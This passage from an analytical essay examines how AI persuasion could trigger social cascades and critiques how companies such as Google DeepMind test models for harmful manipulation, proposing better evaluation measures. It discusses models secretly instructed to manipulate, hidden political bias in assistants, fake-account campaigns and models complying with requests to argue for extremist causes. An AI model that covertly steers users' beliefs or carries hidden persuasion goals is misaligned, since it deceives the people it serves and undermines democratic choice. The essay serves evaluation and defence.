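Opponents can use the same AI tools. If two campaigns each hold equally effective conversations with 5% of voters, their effects cancel. If one reaches 5% and the other 3%, the net change is 2% × 21 points, or about 0.4% of voters. Mobilisation doesn't fully cancel, because equal numbers of extra voters leave the margin unchanged, but two angry crowds in the same square are more dangerous than one. Opponents also find it difficult to answer a steered assistant because they can't see what it tells people in private.

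Discovery can turn people against a campaign. Kokotajlo says that Grok's talk of "white genocide" was so clumsy that it backfired. Suppose the sponsor of a hidden bias in an assistant would gain 0.5% of voters if nobody noticed it and lose 2% if somebody exposed it before the vote. The sponsor would gain on average only if the chance of exposure was below 20%. Exposure after the vote might damage the company, but it would rarely change who had won.

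How quickly a platform removes fake accounts matters as much as how many it removes. In the earlier example of a discussion among 1,000 people with a mean threshold of 40%, a fake majority needed 244 accounts to start a cascade. Suppose an operator adds 60 accounts a week. If the platform removes 30% of the operator's accounts each week, the total levels off at 200 and never reaches 244. If it removes only 20%, the total passes 244 in the eighth week and levels off at about 300. If a cascade then runs its course, deleting all the fake accounts will not bring the old norm back.

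## What evaluations of AI persuasion should measure

Evaluations meant to warn of a cascade need to detect the danger early, because deleting fake accounts afterward may be too late. AI companies test whether their models can manipulate people, but they mostly measure how one conversation affects one person. Applying a threshold model also requires measuring how long the change in that person lasts, who can see it and whether it spreads.

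### What companies test now

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind tests its models. It defines manipulation as influence that gets around a person's ability to reason, unlike rational persuasion, which offers facts and sound arguments. Its nine studies involved 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Depending on the study, participants gave their view of a public policy, divided money between two investment funds or chose between two food supplements.

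About two thirds of the participants then exchanged at least five messages with Gemini 3 Pro, which had secret instructions to argue for one side. The rest read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards everyone stated their view again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a small bonus.

Half of the conversations used a model instructed to manipulate, and the other half used the same model with a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive. Another language model searched the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear, false urgency and pressure to conform. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the version told to manipulate and 8.8% of replies from the other.

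This large difference in tactics often had no detectable effect on the outcome. On public policy, both versions changed beliefs more than the cards did, but neither clearly outdid the other. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less belief change, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. These associations may not be causal, since a model might appeal to fear when someone is already resisting. No tactic was associated with what people did afterwards. Counting manipulative tactics is therefore a poor substitute for measuring their effect.

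Results also varied by subject and country. The model had the most effect on financial decisions and the least on health, and participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's summary of the research, adds that behaviour in a controlled study doesn't necessarily predict behaviour outside it.

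Akbulut and colleagues report odds ratios comparing the AI with the cards. These can't be used directly in a threshold model, because the same ratio can mean different numbers of people persuaded. If the cards change 20% of people's minds, an odds ratio of 2 means the AI changes 33%, or 13 more people in every hundred. If the cards change 2%, it means the AI changes 3.9%, or about two more.

### The level that would trigger action

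In Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, a model reaches the critical level for harmful manipulation if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts". The change must come through interactions with the model, and it must be reasonable to expect severe additional harm. Google DeepMind calls this level exploratory and says it may change substantially.

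The company recommends only moderately strict security for such a model, partly because it expects the harm to develop comparatively slowly and society to be able to defend itself. But a cascade can grow slowly for many rounds and then reach nearly everyone within a few more. Society can use the slow period to respond only if someone is measuring the right things.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes a test with 610 people. Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the cards did on most measures, but not significantly more than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was not near the alert threshold, at which the company looks more closely at whether a model might soon reach the critical level.

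The lack of a significant difference between the two models is weak evidence that they were equally persuasive. Even if 421 people had talked to each model and about 30% had changed their behaviour, the study could reliably have detected only a difference of about 9 percentage points or more. Google DeepMind also gave no figure for the alert threshold in its account of the test, so outsiders can't tell how far below it the model was. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Gemini 3*, complained more generally that the safety report withheld key information or made it hard to understand. Google DeepMind's later *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on harmful manipulation that covers testing by outside organisations.

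### Other companies and the EU

xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) treats harmful manipulation as a dangerous capability, alongside cyber attacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI went the other way in April 2025, when it removed persuasion from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework and left the subject to its rules on how models behave and how people use them. Akbulut and colleagues cite OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out those rules for models, and Anthropic's 2024 measurements of its models' persuasiveness as examples of company documents that address manipulation or something close to it.

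The EU's AI Act bans certain manipulative practices, such as subliminal techniques, only when they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. According to Akbulut and colleagues, the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also defines manipulation mainly by its outcomes. A framework document from METR (2025), an organisation that evaluates AI models, lists four main systemic risks: harmful manipulation, cyber offence, weapons and loss of control.

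An outcome-based definition makes testing before release difficult, because researchers cannot ethically cause participants significant harm to measure it. Akbulut and colleagues study small harms instead, partly because small harms to many individuals might add up to a large one for society. But how they add up depends on whether people influence one another, and the researchers acknowledge that studying one-to-one conversations only partly addresses the manipulation of groups or societies.

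### When a language model plays the person

Companies can test persuasion more cheaply by having one language model try to persuade another model instead of a person. Google DeepMind did this to count Gemini 3 Pro's manipulative tactics, with a second chatbot playing a person making a decision. Akbulut and colleagues found more manipulative tactics in conversations with simulated people than in conversations with real ones, probably because the simulated people interacted differently.

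Some tests don't need a realistic substitute for a person. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) measured whether models would agree to argue for harmful causes such as radicalisation. Recent GPT and Claude models almost never did so on the most extreme topics, while Gemini 3 Pro complied with nearly every request. This is useful evidence about safeguards, because even a capable model can't persuade anyone if it refuses to argue.

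Simulated people are least suitable for estimating how far a change would spread, because their thresholds for adopting a behaviour differ from real people's.

### The same average with different results

Suppose 1,000 people rate their support for a new custom from 0 to 100, and all of them start at 50. One chatbot moves everyone to 52. Another moves 40 people to 100 and leaves everyone else at 50. The average is 52 in both cases, so a study that reported only the average would find the two chatbots equally persuasive.

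Suppose also that these people's thresholds have a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 points, as in the first example population, and that each extra point of support lowers a person's threshold by one point. The chatbot that moves everyone slightly then raises participation from 0.8% to 1.6%. If the 40 people whom the other chatbot converts become lasting activists, they form a committed minority of 4%, which is above the critical mass of 3.7%, so nearly everyone eventually takes part.

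Google DeepMind's main measure of belief change would rank these chatbots the wrong way round. Among people who began neutral or already agreed with the model's side, it counts everyone who moved towards that side, however slightly. By that count, the first chatbot changed the beliefs of 100% of people and the second changed those of 4%.

A survey the next day couldn't show whether the cascade would succeed either, because the activists might still lose interest before participation passed the tipping point.

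The slight shift could also make a cascade easier to start. It lowers the mean threshold from 25% to 23%, which reduces the critical mass from 3.7% to 1.6%, so a later campaign would need fewer than half as many activists. If each point of support lowered thresholds by two points instead of one, the slight shift would start a cascade without any activists. Evaluators therefore need to measure thresholds directly instead of guessing them from attitudes.

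### Measures that a threshold model could use

Each of the following measures supplies a quantity that the earlier calculations had to assume or estimate roughly.

| Measure | What it supplies | A feasible test |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution of effects | The share who might become committed, c | Compare how many people in the AI and control groups change a great deal |
| Persistence | How long that share lasts | Survey people again after a week, a month and three months |
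| Costly behaviour | Real participation, r | Randomly vary the price and visibility of an action |
| Onward transmission | New adopters per persuaded person, k | Treat some members of a group and follow the others |
| Perceived share | The error in people's estimates of support, b | Pay people for accurate estimates after they read a discussion |
| Thresholds | The distribution, F(r) | Let people make binding offers to join if enough others do |
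| Correlation of direction | Whether effects on different users add up or cancel | Ask a model the same contested questions as many different users |
| Reach in ordinary use | How many people the model could influence | Count the users who discuss a subject, without identifying them |

An evaluator can never see how the same person would answer both with and without the conversation. But if 6% of the AI group and 2% of the control group moved by more than 40 points, the conversation probably caused large changes in at least 4% of people. Estimating a share of 4% to within one percentage point requires about 1,500 people, and Google DeepMind already runs studies large enough for this.

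Follow-up surveys show how much of an effect remains, but not whether people forgot the arguments or gave in to friends who disagreed. To find out, an evaluator could invite persuaded participants back after a few days and randomly assign half to talk with several people who hold the opposite view and half to discuss something unrelated. The number of opposing conversations that people withstand would also give a rough estimate of w, which measures stubbornness and helps determine the critical mass in Niu and colleagues' naming game.

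AI persuasion can affect attitudes and behaviour differently, so evaluations should measure behaviour separately. In Google DeepMind's policy studies, the petition was anonymous and US participants could give away at most $3. An evaluator could instead randomly assign participants the option to donate $1, $5 or $20, and tell some of them that the rest of their group would see their names. If the AI's effect disappeared when names were visible, it might still matter in a secret ballot but would be unlikely to start a cascade that depends on people seeing one another act.

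To measure thresholds, an evaluator could give each member of a group $5 and ask how many others would have to donate their $5 before that member would donate too. The evaluator would then carry out these instructions, so a careless answer could cost the member money. Comparing people who had talked to the AI with people who hadn't would show how far the conversation had moved F, the distribution of thresholds. The low end of F matters most at the start of a cascade, but measuring it takes a large sample. If 5% of people have thresholds below some level, estimating that share to within one percentage point takes about 1,800 people in each condition.

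Google DeepMind's protocol doesn't test using a model to write content for an influence campaign, which is how a fake majority would usually be created. An evaluator could have participants read an online discussion in which none, 5% or 20% of the commenters were AI accounts. Participants would then estimate what share of the country agreed, and would be paid according to how close they came to the result of a national poll. Comparing the estimates across conditions would show how much the AI accounts distort the perceived share.

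### Small biases across millions of users

Suppose a chatbot moves each of n users by e points, sometimes towards one side and sometimes towards the other, with no preference overall. If ρ is the correlation between the effects on any two users, the typical net shift is about

e√(1/n + ρ)

If an AI shifts each of a million users by one point and the directions of the shifts are uncorrelated, nearly all the effects cancel, and the net shift is 0.001 points per user. If the correlation is 0.01, the net shift is 0.1 points, a hundred times as much. If every user moves in the same direction, the net shift is one point.

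A study of individual conversations could easily miss a correlation of 0.01. A company can look for the cause of such a correlation more cheaply by asking its model thousands of contested questions, worded as many different users would word them, and checking whether the answers lean the same way. The company would also need an experiment on people to find out whether those answers change anyone's mind. Even a model whose answers show no lean on average could do harm, because if it agreed with everybody it could strengthen two opposing minorities at once.

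The number of people a chatbot reaches matters as much as the direction in which its answers lean. In the covert-persuasion trial by Kalla's team, many users rarely or never gave the chatbot a chance to persuade them. Companies could count both the users and the conversations that touch on a subject over several months, and measure how often the answers favour one side.

### Why whole groups should be randomised

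Most persuasion experiments randomly assign people to talk to an AI or not, then compare the two groups. This works well if participants never influence one another, but otherwise the comparison leaves out some of the effect that a cascade depends on.

Suppose a company has 200 employees, none of whom uses a car-sharing scheme. A chatbot talks to 100 of them about the scheme and persuades five to join. Three more people in that group and three in the other then join because they saw colleagues join. The chatbot led to all eleven people joining, but the usual comparison subtracts the three in the second group from the eight in the first and attributes only five to the chatbot.

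The error would be largest in a successful cascade. If all 200 employees joined, participation would be 100% in both groups, so the measured effect would be zero.

To avoid this problem, an evaluator can randomise whole workplaces, schools or online groups. Comparing the company with similar companies that had no chatbot would reveal all eleven new members. Comparing employees within the company would still show that five of them joined because of their own conversations. Each direct convert therefore accounts for an average of 2.2 new members, including the convert. Since this total equals 1/(1−k), k is about 0.55.

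A more informative design also varies the share of each group that talks to the AI. The evaluator could randomly assign groups to have 0%, 5%, 20% or 50% of their members, chosen at random, talk to it, and measure adoption among the remaining members to see how far the effect spreads. A steady rise in adoption as the share increases would suggest ordinary influence, while a sudden jump between 5% and 20% would suggest a tipping point. In some groups, the evaluator could instead choose people who all know one another, to test whether converts are less likely to revert when they are clustered than when they are scattered.

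Many social networks have no clear boundaries. Researchers can divide such a network into clusters with few ties between them and randomise the clusters, but some influence will still spread between clusters and make the measured effect too small. Centola's health-forum experiment largely avoided this by building separate networks and placing strangers in them, but it left out existing friendships, through which much real persuasion presumably passes.

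### Cost, ethics and rare events

Group experiments need more participants because members of a group tend to behave alike. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.05 between members' outcomes, the sample must be 2.2 times (1 + 24 × 0.05) as large as it would be for unconnected individuals. When a group tips completely or not at all, the correlation is close to 1, and 25 people provide little more information than one.

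This makes rare tipping very hard to detect. If AI raised the chance that a group tips from 1% to 3%, an experiment would need about 770 groups in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With 24 people in each group, that comes to about 37,000 participants, more than three times the number in Google DeepMind's nine studies combined. Even if none of the 60 groups in a smaller experiment tipped, the true chance of tipping could still be nearly 5%.

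An evaluator could get more information by starting with groups that are already close to tipping. Suppose a planted minority just below the critical mass tips 20% of groups alone, and 60% when an AI also talks to the ordinary members. Fewer than 30 groups per condition would be enough to detect that difference. The experiment would show whether AI can tip groups that are already close to tipping, but not how many real groups are that close.

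The ethical problems are also greater than in a study of individuals. Google DeepMind used invented charities, funds and supplements, and explained the deception to participants afterwards with a video and a quiz. But if an experiment changes a real group's norm, telling people the truth may not change it back. The experiment may also affect friends and colleagues who never agreed to take part. Evaluators could limit these risks by working in closed groups where everyone consents, and by studying trivial conventions or mildly beneficial behaviour such as giving to charity. The results would be weaker evidence about bitterly contested norms.

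A model's tipping risk depends on the thresholds of the society where it is used, so a company can't find that risk by studying the model alone. Suppose a model lowers everyone's threshold by two percentage points in two populations. The critical mass falls to 1.6% in the population with a mean threshold of 25%, as in the two-chatbot example, but only to 17.5% in the population with a mean of 40%. A campaign that could get 2% of people to commit would now succeed in the first population and still fall far short in the second.

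The objection is correct, and it is a reason not to set a single pass mark for cascade risk. But an evaluator can measure how much a model changes thresholds, commitment and perceived support, then calculate the consequences for a range of populations. Studying the model separately from the society also saves money, because several companies could share one large study of how people in a country influence one another, and each could then run smaller tests of its own models. They would need to repeat the shared study for different topics and countries, and periodically as people became more used to AI.

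### What to measure before and after release

Before release, a company can recruit participants and, within a few weeks, measure the distribution of effects, behaviour that requires some sacrifice, changes in thresholds and the effect of AI accounts on perceived support. It can also check the direction of the model's answers automatically. A follow-up after one month may fit into the schedule, but one after three months or more probably won't. The company could start with the long-term results for its previous model and correct them once it has data on the new one.

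Evaluators can measure reach in ordinary use, persistence over many months and most onward transmission only once people are using the model, although small group experiments could give an early estimate of k. Companies should also keep checking the direction of a model's answers after release, because a new hidden instruction can change it overnight. Under version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind repeats its full assessment of a released model when a new version gains important capabilities that could undermine the case that its risks are acceptable. An instruction to favour one candidate requires no new capability, so it might not lead to a new assessment.

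Google DeepMind also uses monitoring after release to update its risk assessments, but no AI company has all the relevant data. A company may know that a customer generated 10,000 comments without knowing where they appeared or who read them. Social media platforms can see the comments and who read them, but often can't tell which model wrote them. Estimating what share of a discussion is fake therefore requires AI companies and platforms to combine their records, preferably with independent oversight. The part of METR's framework on monitoring after release includes independent external assessors.

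Those who monitor a released model should watch for changes in k as well as in the number of people persuaded. If k rose from 0.5 to 0.8, each direct convert would lead to five adopters in total instead of two, so the same campaign would have two and a half times the effect. The population would still be below its tipping point, and there might still be time to stop the campaign.
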